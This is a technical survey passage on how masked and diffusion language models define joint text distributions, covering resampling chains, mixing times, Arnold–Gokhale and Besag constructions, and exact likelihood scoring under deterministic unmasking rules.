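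They prefer random order because it gives a single distribution, whereas different fixed orders can give different ones. That distribution still depends on how often each position is chosen, and equal rates are a natural choice but not the only one. In the two-token example, agreement is 75% when A and B are redrawn equally often and 80% when A is redrawn twice as often as B.

Yamakoshi and colleagues compared 5,000 sentences from resampling and 5,000 from Metropolis–Hastings, all 11 tokens long, with sentences from BERT's training data. The rank correlation between word frequencies in the samples and in the training data was 0.75 for resampling and 0.48 for Metropolis–Hastings. Resampling produced slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions.

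They also asked 1,016 people to rate sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Short sentences from resampling scored about 10 points below Wikipedia sentences and 15 points above those from Metropolis–Hastings. Longer sentences from resampling did worse. One low-rated sample was "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

This reverses the ranking that Goyal and colleagues found. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest that translation keeps the text close to a good source sentence, and that problems with Metropolis–Hastings may appear only in long runs. They ran chains for 50,000 epochs, each with as many redraws as the sentence has tokens, while Goyal and colleagues ran theirs for 33 epochs for translation. The task cannot be the whole explanation, because Goyal and colleagues' ratings of free text also favoured Metropolis–Hastings. The free-text chains ran for only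 100 epochs, so run length remains a plausible cause.

Plain resampling also got stuck, and in some runs the sentence didn't change for 5,000 epochs in a row. Resampling rarely changes a phrase such as "Papua New Guinea" because each word is very likely given the other two. To prevent this, Yamakoshi and colleagues gave the chain a 0.1% chance per epoch of returning to a fully masked text.

With restarts, the chain's long-run distribution is that of texts at a random time after a fully masked start, on average about 1,000 epochs later. This would be close to the original stationary distribution if the chain usually converged well within that time. Yamakoshi and colleagues report that chains from likely and unlikely starting sentences soon had similar scores, which supports fast convergence. But chains can have similar scores while containing quite different sentences, and the 5,000-epoch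 stretches suggest that convergence is sometimes much slower. The good match with the training data therefore supports resampling with restarts more clearly than it supports the stationary distribution, which they call BERT's prior.

### Four joint distributions for two tokens

Torroba Hennigen and Kim avoided sampling by hiding only two tokens in a sentence and computing the probability of every possible pair. They kept the rest of the sentence fixed and compared the following four constructions, where a and b are the tokens that fill the two gaps and ∝ means "proportional to".

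**Independent.** Multiply the probabilities from a single pass with both tokens hidden:

P(a, b) = q(a) × q(b)

**Product.** Multiply the two full conditionals, as in the corrected reading of Wang and Cho:

P(a, b) ∝ q(a | b) × q(b | a)

**Besag.** Choose a pivot pair (a₀, b₀) and multiply ratios of full conditionals:

P(a, b) ∝ [q(a | b) / q(a₀ | b)] × [q(b | a₀) / q(b₀ | a₀)]

**Arnold–Gokhale.** Find the joint distribution P whose full conditionals are nearest to the network's, by minimising

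Σ_b KL(q(· | b) ‖ P(· | b)) + Σ_a KL(q(· | a) ‖ P(· | a))

Arnold and Gokhale published an algorithm for this in 1998. It starts with all pairs equally likely and repeatedly replaces P(a, b) with

[q(a | b) + q(b | a)] / [1 / P(a) + 1 / P(b)]

rescaling the results to sum to one each time. In the two-token example, every single-token probability is 0.5 at the start, so the denominator is the same for all four texts. The numerator is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 when the tokens agree and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 when they differ. The first update therefore gives 75% agreement, and later updates leave it there.

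| Construction | A and B agree | A is "yes" | B is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Product | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Besag, pivot "no no" | 90% | 79% | 86% |
| Arnold–Gokhale | 75% | 50% | 50% |

The network is symmetric between "yes" and "no", so the imbalance in the Besag row comes entirely from the choice of pivot. The order of the tokens in the formula also matters. If we swap the roles of A and B but keep "no no" as the pivot, the tokens agree 60% of the time and A is "yes" only 14% of the time.

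Random-order resampling also gives 75%, but the match with Arnold–Gokhale depends on "yes" and "no" being equally likely. Resampling weights each context by how often it comes up, while Arnold–Gokhale weights all contexts equally. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) applies resampling to autoregressive models by prompting for one variable at a time. It calls the stationary distribution "only one notion among many" of a best-fitting joint distribution and names Arnold–Gokhale as another.

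### Which construction fits real text

Torroba Hennigen and Kim tested the constructions on BERT-base and BERT-large. They used 1,000 examples each from SNLI, a set of sentences for testing logical inference, and XSUM, a set of news summaries. They hid either two random tokens or two neighbouring ones. The main measure was pair perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty per token when the construction predicts the true pair. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. The results for neighbouring tokens were:

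| Construction | BERT-base, SNLI | BERT-base, XSUM | BERT-large, SNLI | BERT-large, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 74.7 | 39.3 | 104.1 | 103.9 |
| Product, raw scores | 13,568 | 2,210 | 8,537 | 1,328 |
| Product, probabilities | 126.1 | 47.6 | 93.3 | 36.7 |
| Besag | 589.0 | 174.3 | 458.3 | 164.2 |
| Arnold–Gokhale | 21.6 | 8.4 | 15.6 | 6.6 |

Arnold–Gokhale had the lowest pair perplexity in all four columns, and also for random pairs, where the differences were smaller. In the first column, the probability it gave the true pair was, in geometric mean, about 12 times that given by the independent construction. The product of probabilities did worse than the independent construction in five of the eight comparisons, even though neighbouring words are not independent.

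Torroba Hennigen and Kim show how the product can fail by masking "man is" in the SNLI sentence "The man is at the casino". After "man", BERT gives "is" a probability of about 0.02 and "was" about 0.33. It gives "man" a probability of about 0.00002 before "is" and about 0.03 before "was". Multiplying these probabilities gives "man was" about 25,000 times the weight of "man is". The independent construction gives "man is" a probability of about 0.2%, far more than the product does.

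The raw-score product has by far the worst perplexities, although Goyal and colleagues got their best free text from it. These results are compatible because a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on a few fluent texts can produce good samples while giving most real texts almost no probability. A construction that generates good text may therefore be a poor description of how likely texts are.

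Torroba Hennigen and Kim also measured how well each construction preserves BERT's full conditionals. They averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence over every possible word in the other gap, and then over the true words only. The table gives these figures for BERT-base on neighbouring tokens in SNLI, along with the perplexity when one token of the pair is hidden and the other is visible:

| Construction | Single-token perplexity | Divergence, all contexts | Divergence, true contexts |
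|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13.8 (BERT's own conditionals) | 4.014 | 1.876 |
| Product, raw scores | 23.5 | 1.543 | 0.607 |
| Product, probabilities | 18.4 | 1.967 | 0.366 |
| Besag | 17.7 | 2.099 | 0.416 |
| Arnold–Gokhale | 13.3 | 0.018 | 0.181 |

The conditionals of the Arnold–Gokhale distribution predict single tokens slightly better than BERT's own, scoring 13.3 against 13.8, where lower is better. They did better in all four SNLI comparisons and in none of the four on XSUM. Torroba Hennigen and Kim suggest that making conditionals nearly compatible regularises them, smoothing out errors. Combining predictions from both directions could have the same effect whether or not the result is compatible. Ensembles of conditionals combine predictions in this way, and they improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

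In the last two columns, the divergence is ten times as large in the true contexts as across all contexts. This weakness arises because Arnold–Gokhale gives every entry in BERT's vocabulary equal influence, although most of the more than 28,000 entries make no sense next to a given word. It therefore fits BERT's conditionals best in contexts that hardly ever occur.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions* that the best joint distribution is undefined until someone decides how much each context counts. In the two-token example, giving errors in predicting A twice the weight of errors in predicting B moves the nearest joint distribution from 75% agreement to 80%. Counting only errors in predicting A moves it to 90%, and the conditionals alone can't determine which weighting is right.

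### Why these methods do not scale to full texts

Two gaps can be filled by about 800 million pairs of tokens, and Torroba Hennigen and Kim needed more than 28,000 passes through BERT per example. A third gap would raise the number of combinations to about 2 × 10¹³.

The product and Besag constructions can give a text's relative weight quickly, but not the total needed to turn it into a probability. Torroba Hennigen and Kim tried to estimate the product's total using samples from GPT-2, and found the estimate "quite poor". Arnold–Gokhale is even harder to compute because each update changes the whole table. The independent construction avoids this problem because its probabilities already sum to one.

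Some tasks need only relative weights. Brooks, Calef and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models*, used the Besag construction to rank ways of filling two to five neighbouring gaps. Their program fills the gaps from left to right and keeps the few best partial answers at each step. Their pivot consists of mask symbols, which BERT often receives as context. Each new word's score is its log-probability minus the log-probability BERT gives to the mask symbol in that position.

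On 100,000 examples from the Brown corpus, a collection of English prose, the correction raised the rate of finding the correct two tokens from 26.4% to 28.8%. With five gaps, the rate rose from 0.74% to 0.92%. The correction also helped BERT-large and a smaller version of BERT, but it made RoBERTa worse. Its theoretical basis is weak, because the mask symbol is never a correct answer in training and its predicted probability doesn't estimate anything in the data. Brooks and colleagues nevertheless found that this probability depends on the context in a way that can improve the ranking.

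Another option is to search only among simple joint distributions. Wu and colleagues study d yes/no variables and allow only joint distributions in which the variables interact in pairs. Under their conditions, if a program is given the answers to B randomly chosen queries, its average avoidable error is at most proportional to d²/B, so the number of queries doesn't have to grow exponentially with d. But this error is measured against the best distribution in the restricted family, which may itself be far from the network's conditionals. The theorem also requires the interactions to be fairly weak, and interactions between neighbouring words are often too strong.

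### How long resampling takes

Resampling is the most practical of these methods for full texts because it needs neither a table nor a total. It can sample from the stationary distribution only if the chain approaches that distribution in a reasonable number of steps. The mixing time is the number of steps until the starting text hardly matters.

Sana and colleagues proved two theorems about the mixing time of random-order resampling. The first gives a condition for fast mixing. For each pair of positions, take the largest change in the prediction at one that changing the token at the other can cause, measured by total variation distance. Add up these influences on each position, and let α be the largest sum. If α is below 1, the chain comes within ε of its stationary distribution after at most

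L / (1 − α) × (log L + log(1/ε))

steps for a text of L tokens.

In the proof, two chains start from different texts, and each step redraws the same position in both. This can remove a difference at that position or create one. When α is below 1, the expected number of differences falls at every step until the chains meet. In the two-token example, changing B moves the probability that A is "yes" from 0.9 to 0.1, so B's influence on A is 0.8. A's influence on B is 0.2. α is the larger of the two, 0.8, so the chain mixes quickly.

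BERT meets this condition only at extreme temperatures. Sana and colleagues estimated that α is at least 1.04 at a temperature of 10 and at least 0.94 at 11, where the output is unrelated words. The condition is stricter than necessary because it uses the worst possible context. In their experiments, pairs of RoBERTa chains changed from slow to fast at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. Below that, the chains typically failed to meet within 10,000 steps. The normal sampling temperature of 1 is therefore in the slow range.

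The second theorem concerns groups of similar texts that are hard to leave. Suppose that whenever replacing one token would take the chain out of the group, the current token scores at least Δ higher than the replacement. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a temperature of τ, the chance of leaving in one step is at most V × e^(−Δ/τ). If the group also has no more than half of the stationary probability, the mixing time is at least e^(Δ/τ) / (4V). This lower bound grows exponentially in 1/τ as the temperature falls.

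For BERT's vocabulary, this bound is too weak to be useful at normal temperature. The deepest trap that Sana and colleagues found has a Δ of 7.46, so the theorem implies only that mixing takes at least 0.014 steps. The evidence that BERT mixes slowly comes from the experiments.

Slow mixing may also affect what a network learns. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024) proved that when resampling from the true distribution mixes quickly, masked training does not need much more data than fitting the joint distribution directly. The guarantee weakens as mixing slows. Strongly linked words therefore slow the chain and also weaken the guarantee that good conditionals imply a good joint distribution. The theorem assumes that the learned conditionals are compatible, and Li and colleagues warn that resampling may amplify errors when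 the conditionals are incompatible.

### Traps and recurring topics

Sana and colleagues ran 30 BERT chains for 10,000 steps each at temperature 1. They counted a chain as trapped when the meaning of its text, as measured by a separate language model, barely changed over 300 steps. They found 17 traps, which lasted 150 to 4,950 steps and averaged 671.

The longest trap was a string of 15 full stops. BERT gave each full stop a probability of at least 0.997 given the others, so the string stayed unchanged through about 330 redraws of each token. Another chain spent 650 steps on "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar". Four of the 17 traps met the theorem's condition. In the other 13, at least one word was not the most probable word under BERT, but the surrounding words kept the sentence from changing. One chain spent more than 3,000 steps moving among versions of a sentence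 about population density.

A chain can also lose its starting topic without converging. In another experiment, Sana and colleagues started 50 chains from texts about health, sport, science, food or technology. Every 200 steps, a classifier scored each chain's text on nine topics, with the scores summing to one. After 10,000 steps, the average score for the original topic had fallen from 0.63–0.85 to 0.04–0.20, depending on the topic. In 46 of the 50 chains, the score for politics rose at least once above one ninth, the value for an even split, and in one chain it reached 0.979.

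This does not mean that BERT's stationary distribution is mostly political, because each chain had about 50 chances to cross a fairly low threshold, and most had left politics by the end. Only the group of chains that started with food finished with an average politics score above one ninth, and two of its ten chains accounted for this. Sana and colleagues interpret politics as one of several regions that chains visit and leave. Measuring how much of the stationary distribution is political would require runs long enough to enter and leave all the major regions many times.

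BERT's stationary distribution exists, but it may not describe the text a user would see in a run of feasible length. Someone who stopped one of these chains after 10,000 steps might get a political sentence, a line about a musical or a row of full stops. How often each occurs would depend on the starting text and the number of steps, and could be very different from its probability under the stationary distribution.

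## Likelihood studies of diffusion language models

Diffusion language models avoid the slow mixing of resampling because they start from a text made only of gaps, fill the gaps and stop. The finished texts follow a definite distribution even if the network's conditionals are incompatible, so any given text has a probability under the model, called its likelihood. The likelihood depends on the unmasking rule, and researchers usually scored these models under a rule that hardly anyone used to generate text.

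### Current models

Turok and colleagues trace diffusion language models back to order-agnostic NADE, which Benigno Uria, Iain Murray and Hugo Larochelle published in 2014. Order-agnostic NADE is a single network trained to predict the parts of an example in random order. In 2022, Emiel Hoogeboom and colleagues trained an any-order autoregressive model with a diffusion-style objective. Later papers proved that the usual objective for masked diffusion is the objective of an any-order autoregressive model.

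Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, date the turning point to 2024, when small diffusion models began to match autoregressive ones in quality. LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion) followed in 2025. The LLaDA family has since grown to 100 billion parameters, and NVIDIA has released the Nemotron Diffusion models. Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026). Anyone can download these models, but Inception's Mercury 2 is available only as a commercial service.

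| Family | Parameters (billions) | Starting text | Tokens per block | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 8–100 | Mask symbols | 32 | Highest confidence |
| Nemotron Diffusion | 3–35 | Mask symbols | 16 | Highest confidence |
| DiffusionGemma | 26 | Random tokens | 256 | Entropy limit |

All three families write in blocks. The program finishes one block before it starts the next, so a text can have any length.

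Unlike a masked model, DiffusionGemma starts each block as random tokens, and the network predicts the original text from a partly random version. A program can therefore revise any token in the current block, and a visible token may still be noise. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presents Sigma, which differs even more from masked models because it adds noise to the vectors that represent tokens. The theorems on filling gaps don't directly cover either model.

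The best of these models are useful but still trail comparable autoregressive ones. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Mercury 2 answered 75.2% correctly, DiffusionGemma 73.2% and LLaDA 2.1 Flash 68.7%. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model that Google DeepMind turned into DiffusionGemma, answered 82.3%. The main attraction of diffusion models is speed. DiffusionGemma produces about 1,500 tokens per second on one graphics processor, about five times as many as an optimised version of Gemma 4.

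### Two choices at each step

A policy consists of the unmasking rule, which chooses the positions to fill, and the network, which gives probabilities only for the tokens to put there.

Suppose a program fills a text in T steps. Write S_t for the set of positions it fills at step t, and v_t for the tokens visible before that step. The rule picks S_t with probability r(S_t | v_t), and the network gives token x_i probability q(x_i | v_t). The probability of producing text x by one particular order is the product, over all the steps, of

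r(S_t | v_t) × the product of q(x_i | v_t) over the positions i in S_t

Different orders can produce the same text, so the text's total probability is the sum of this product over all orders. These totals make up the induced distribution, the joint distribution over finished texts that a network and a sampler produce together. Turok and colleagues describe the family of these distributions, with one member for each rule.

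In the running example, always filling A first gives "yes yes" a probability of 0.30, and always filling B first gives it 0.45. Choosing between the two orders with equal probability gives 0.375. By adjusting the probability of each order, a designer can get any value from 0.30 to 0.45 without changing the network.

A rule can also depend on the tokens already in the text. For example, a third token, C, might be "yes" half the time and have no effect on the network's predictions of A and B. The program fills C first. If C is "yes", it fills A and then B, and if C is "no", it fills B and then A. In the finished texts, A and B agree 60% of the time when C is "yes" and 90% of the time when C is "no". The rule has created a link between C and the other tokens that is absent from the network's conditionals. If the conditionals were compatible, no rule that fills one token per step could do this.

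### The evidence lower bound

Most studies have scored masked models as if the program filled one randomly chosen position at a time. All L! orders of the L positions are then equally likely, so the probability of a text is the average of P_π(x) over all orders π. A text of 100 tokens has about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, far too many to compute P_π(x) for each.

Researchers instead use the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

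ELBO(x) = the average over orders π of log P_π(x)

The ELBO averages the text's log-probability over generation orders, while the true log-probability under random-order generation is the logarithm of the text's average probability over those orders. By Jensen's inequality, the ELBO is never above the true log-probability. A program can estimate the ELBO from a small sample of orders.

It can also estimate the ELBO in the way that masked models train. It draws a hiding rate t between zero and one, hides each token with probability t, adds up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens and divides by t. To see why this works, take a token i and a set of n other tokens. A random order fills exactly those n tokens before i with probability

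n! × (L − n − 1)! / L!

Random hiding leaves exactly those n tokens visible with probability (1 − t)ⁿ × t^(L−n). Dividing this probability by t and averaging over t gives the same expression. Each prediction therefore has the same weight in both calculations, and reducing the training penalty raises the ELBO.

For "yes yes" in the running example, the ELBO is the average of log 0.30 and log 0.45, or log 0.367. The exponentiated ELBO for every text is:

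| Text (A B) | A first | B first | Random order | Exponentiated ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes yes | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| yes no | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| no yes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| no no | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0.935** |

The last column adds up to less than one, so it isn't a probability distribution. The bound is exact for a text only if every order gives that text the same probability, so it is exact for all texts only when the conditionals are compatible. LLaDA's conditionals are not compatible, and Taguchi's measurements imply that the probabilities two orders give a 100-token text can differ by a factor of about 300.

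The ELBO also doesn't match the way people generate text. LLaDA, Dream, SDAR and Nemotron Diffusion all choose positions by deterministic rules, such as filling the position with the most confident prediction. Turok and colleagues found no large-scale masked model whose developers got their main results with random unmasking, which lowers quality. The ELBO doesn't bound the probability of a text under these deterministic rules. For "yes yes", 0.367 is above the A-first probability and below the B-first one.

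### Exact likelihood by replaying the rule

Turok and colleagues propose an algorithm called DUEL, short for Deterministic Unmasking Exact Likelihood, that scores a text under the rule in use:

1. Hide every position in the text.
2. Run the network and apply the unmasking rule to find the positions it would fill next.
3. Add the log-probabilities that the network gives the true tokens at those positions.
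4. Reveal the true tokens there, and repeat from step 2 until no position is hidden.

They prove that the total is exactly the log-probability that the sampler would produce this text, provided that the rule for picking positions is deterministic. Such a rule always picks the same positions when the same tokens are visible in the same places, but the sampler still draws the tokens at random.

The proof shows that only one order can produce any given text. Replaying the rule on the text gives one order. If another order could produce the same text, the two would differ at some first step. The same tokens are visible in both just before that step, so the rule must pick the same positions in both, which is a contradiction. Every other order therefore has probability zero, and the sum over orders reduces to a single term. Every factor for the rule in that term equals one, so only the network's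 predictions remain.

Under the rule that fills C first, if all three tokens are "yes", the replay reveals C, whose value has probability 0.5, then A, with probability 0.5, and then B, with probability 0.6. The product is 0.15. If C is "no" and the others are "yes", the replay reveals B before A, and the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. The program doesn't need the order in advance, because running the network determines each step.

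Details of a rule that seem minor can affect the result. In the two-token example, both predictions start at 50/50, so a rule that fills the most confident position first needs a way to break the tie. Turok and colleagues break ties in favour of the earlier position, so A comes first and the tokens agree 60% of the time. If ties went to the later position, the tokens would agree 90% of the time.

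The theorem covers rules that use confidence, margins or thresholds, including rules that fill several positions per step or work block by block. It doesn't cover rules that choose positions at random, or samplers that hide finished tokens again and replace them. Suppose a program fills A, fills B, then hides A and draws it again. It can reach "yes yes" with either value in A's first draw, so there are two ways to produce the text:

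(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.45

A longer text with many revisions has too many such histories to sum over. This limits the method's use with recent models such as LLaDA and Nemotron Diffusion, which both feature remasking and self-correction, according to Kuleshov and colleagues.

Standard DUEL scores also leave out changes to the token probabilities, such as cutting off unlikely tokens. A tester could replay a text with the altered probabilities, but many real texts would then have zero probability. Perplexity scores for autoregressive models normally leave out such changes too.

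### Perplexity under the rule in use

Turok and colleagues used DUEL to rescore existing models without retraining them. Perplexity fell for every masked model they tested. The table compares MDLM and BD3-LM, which are small research models, with an autoregressive model of similar size and training. It compares LLaDA with Llama 3, which is the same size but was trained on different data.

| Model and test text | ELBO | DUEL | Autoregressive model |
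|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, web pages | 22.98 | 21.86 | 17.54 |
| BD3-LM with blocks of four, web pages | 20.73 | 19.73 | 17.54 |
| MDLM, One Billion Word Benchmark | 31.78 | 29.03 | 22.83 |
| LLaDA-8B, Wikitext | 15.29 | 14.50 | 7.94 |
| LLaDA-8B, AG News | 85.17 | 78.91 | 41.29 |

For the small models, DUEL removed 12–32% of the gap to the autoregressive model on text like their training data. On other kinds of text it removed 22–82%, though the 82% comes from a single combination of model and data set.

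Scores can differ between the ELBO and DUEL for two reasons. The ELBO is a loose bound on the likelihood under random-order generation, and the rule in use may also predict text better than a random order does. In the running example, suppose A and B agree in 90% of the data. The average penalty per text is 1.131 under the ELBO and 1.091 under exact random-order scoring. The exact penalty falls to 1.018 if B always comes first but rises to 1.245 if A does, so an exact score can be worse than the ELBO. The lower perplexities in the table are evidence that the tested rules are better than the average order for these networks, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing a loose bound with an exact score.

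The tests also used blocks of only four tokens. MDLM filled the position with the most confident prediction first, but only within each block, so its order was never far from left to right. These results don't show how it would score if it could fill any position in the text next.

### The compute gap

An earlier scaling study found that masked models need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss (the average penalty per token). It scored the autoregressive models exactly and the masked ones with the ELBO. Turok and colleagues rescored the study's masked models, which have between 19 million and about 1 billion parameters, under left-to-right unmasking. At the largest training budget, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the masked models then needed 9.4 times as much compute as the autoregressive models, down from 15.9 times.

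The loss changed much less, from 2.897 to 2.825, while the autoregressive models had a loss of 2.436. But loss falls so slowly as compute grows that an improvement of about 2.5% would take a lot of extra compute to achieve by scaling alone.

These figures depend on extrapolation. To match the autoregressive loss at 10²⁰ operations, a masked model would need nearly 10²¹, more than any model in the study used. At the smallest budget, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, both estimates stay within the tested range, and the gap falls from a factor of 14.6 to 10.0. Extrapolation alone therefore does not explain the reduction, although the size of the reduction is less certain at larger budgets.

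The comparison also covers only left-to-right order, while large masked models usually fill the positions with the most confident predictions first. The gap in training efficiency may also be changing. Kuleshov and colleagues report that later studies have made diffusion training more efficient, and cite *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) among them.

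### Multiple-choice answers

In many multiple-choice tests, a program scores each candidate answer by its likelihood and picks the one with the highest score. The scoring method can therefore change which answer counts as the model's. Turok and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B on six tasks and found these accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | ELBO | DUEL, most confident first | DUEL, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
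| LSAT reading comprehension | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| LogiQA | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| PIQA | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| MuTual | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| **Average** | **54.3** | **56.8** | **58.5** |

The largest gain over the ELBO was 9.7 points, on LSAT reading comprehension. Every column uses the same network, so the statement that LLaDA-8B "gets 55% on LSAT reading comprehension" is incomplete without the scoring rule.

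Both DUEL columns are exact for their own rules, but left-to-right scoring was more accurate on five of the six tasks, so exactness is not the only source of the gains. Some orders use better predictions than others, and the best order for scoring an answer need not be the one LLaDA uses to write it. Turok and colleagues kept only tasks whose answers average about 18 tokens or more, so the gains would probably be smaller on tests with short answers.

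### Choosing between samplers

The ELBO of a text doesn't depend on the rule for choosing which positions to fill next, so it can't help a user choose a rule. DUEL gives each rule its own score. Turok and colleagues compared three rules (left-to-right order, highest confidence, and largest margin between the top two tokens), filling one, two, four or eight positions per pass. For each pair of samplers, they asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which of two generated texts was better.

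The judge had a statistically clear preference in 14 of the 24 pairs, and DUEL ranked the same sampler higher in all 14. MAUVE, which compares generated text with real text, agreed with the judge in 12 of them. Generative perplexity, the perplexity of the generated text under a different model, agreed in eight. All three measures agreed with the judge on every clear pair for LLaDA-8B, so DUEL's advantage over the other two came entirely from the pairs for a model with 110 million parameters.

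Generative perplexity fails because repetitive text is easy to predict. When the small model filled several positions at once from left to right, it produced the most repetitive text. These samples had the best generative perplexity, but the judge ranked them worst. DUEL avoids this problem by scoring real text, so a sampler can't improve its score by repeating itself.

### Two causes of order dependence

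Order dependence from incompatible conditionals disappears if the network has learned every conditional exactly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion*, note that this holds even for rules that choose the next position from the network's predictions. This follows from the replay argument, because a deterministic rule gives each text one order, and compatible conditionals give the text the same probability in every order.

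Filling several positions in one pass is a separate source of distortion that better conditionals don't remove. It can produce mixtures such as "New Aires". The distortion grows with the dependence between the tokens. If A and B agree in 90% of the data and the network is perfect, filling both at once produces a distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data is 0.37. Filling them one at a time reduces the divergence to zero.

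Turok and colleagues point out that the sampler does draw the tokens within a step independently, so treating them as independent is exact. Changing the number of tokens per step changes the distribution, and DUEL is exact for each version. A DUEL score therefore includes the effects of both incompatibility between the conditionals and parallel filling. A tester can isolate incompatibility by comparing different orders with one token per step. To measure the effect of parallel filling, the tester can vary the number of tokens per step while keeping the order as similar as possible.

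Samplers can reduce the errors from filling gaps in parallel by choosing positions that depend little on each other. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* describes PUNT, a sampler that tests for this dependence directly. PUNT draws a candidate token for every gap and sorts the gaps by confidence, then temporarily fills half of them and checks whether the predictions for the others change. If a gap's prediction changes by more than a set amount, PUNT leaves that gap for a later step. Repeating the test with different halves takes about log₂ m passes for m gaps, so four gaps take two tests.

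DiffusionGemma's sampler uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, to decide which tokens to accept together. The dependence among a group of tokens can't exceed the sum of their entropies minus the largest one. The sampler sorts positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts as many as it can while keeping this upper bound at or below 0.1. In the running example, each token has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler would accept only one at a time. The bound is only as reliable as the network's uncertainty estimates, because a confident but wrong prediction has low entropy.

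### Effects that come from favouring likely tokens

Some common settings, such as picking the most likely token instead of drawing from the probabilities, make the order matter even with perfect conditionals and one token per step. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) illustrates this with a small data set. With words in place of the paper's symbols, 34% of the texts begin with "red car", 21% with "red bus", 35% with "blue car" and 10% with "blue bus".

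Suppose a program must fill two gaps, the first with "red" or "blue" and the second with "car" or "bus". "Blue car" is the most common pair, but "red" is more common than "blue" overall, and "car" is more common than "bus". A program that fills both gaps at once, choosing the most likely word for each, writes "red car". The paper uses this as an argument against parallel generation. But a program that fills the gaps one at a time from left to right also writes "red car", because "car" is more likely than "bus" after "red". Only a program that fills the second gap first writes "blue car", because "blue" is slightly more likely than "red" before "car".

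In another such setting, the program draws a token for every gap and then keeps only the one with the highest probability. Suppose two independent tokens are each "yes" with probability 0.9. The program keeps a "no" in the first round only if it drew "no" for both, which has probability 0.01. It then redraws the other token. In the finished texts, "no" makes up 5.5% of the tokens instead of 10%. DUEL's theorem doesn't cover this procedure, because the choice of position depends on a token the program has just drawn. Ranking positions by the probability of their most likely token, before drawing anything, avoids the problem.

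### Task performance under different rules

Benchmarks measure how all these effects combine. In the earlier comparison on programming problems, three similar rules differed by up to ten problems out of 164. Less similar rules can differ by much more.

Zhou, Hu and Huang (2026), in *DOS*, designed a rule that uses the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly each position draws on the others. For each gap, it adds up the attention that goes to visible tokens, and it fills the gap with the highest total first. Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on existing models without further training. They treated the whole answer as one block and filled one position per step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

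| Rule | GSM8K, LLaDA-8B | GSM8K, Dream-7B | HumanEval, LLaDA-8B | HumanEval, Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 31.7 | 31.1 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| Lowest entropy | 33.1 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| Largest margin | 33.8 | 30.8 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| DOS | 84.3 | 80.2 | 42.7 | 59.2 |

Parallel filling can't explain these differences, because every rule filled one position at a time. The differences must come from errors in the conditionals, from a preference for likely tokens, or from both.

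Using a single block probably makes the other rules perform worse than they do in normal use. In the earlier comparison, LLaDA solved 45.7% of HumanEval with the highest-confidence rule, more than it solved with DOS here. The two studies used different settings, so this doesn't show which rule is better. But Zhou and colleagues also found that existing rules did much worse on GSM8K with one block of 512 tokens than with blocks of 32, while DOS did about equally well with both.

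*Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* suggests why long blocks might cause problems. In tests on LLaDA, the most confident predictions were close to the prompt and near the end of the block. Those near the end were often end-of-text symbols. If a program fills in these symbols early, it leaves too little room for the answer. Short blocks prevent this because the program can't fill most of the later positions until it finishes the earlier blocks.

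Choosing positions by confidence can also favour the next few words over more important decisions. Kim and colleagues, who compared the syntax trees of generated programs, found that a network may predict that a program needs a particular statement but not where it belongs. The probability of that statement is then spread over many positions, so confidence is low at each one. The rule fills nearby, predictable tokens first and ends up close to left-to-right order.

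The results for PUNT are further evidence that the choice of which positions to fill matters, apart from the effect of filling several at once. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, PUNT was up to 16% more accurate than other samplers, including ones that fill one position at a time. The paper reports that PUNT tends to lay out the structure of paragraphs before filling in details. This might explain the gain, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

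DiffusionGemma allows another comparison, because the same weights can also generate text autoregressively. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Google DeepMind measured scores of 69.1% in diffusion mode and 84.2% in autoregressive mode. The scores on GPQA Diamond were 73.2% and 79.8%. On IFEval, the two modes were almost equal, at 97.4% and 97.2%.

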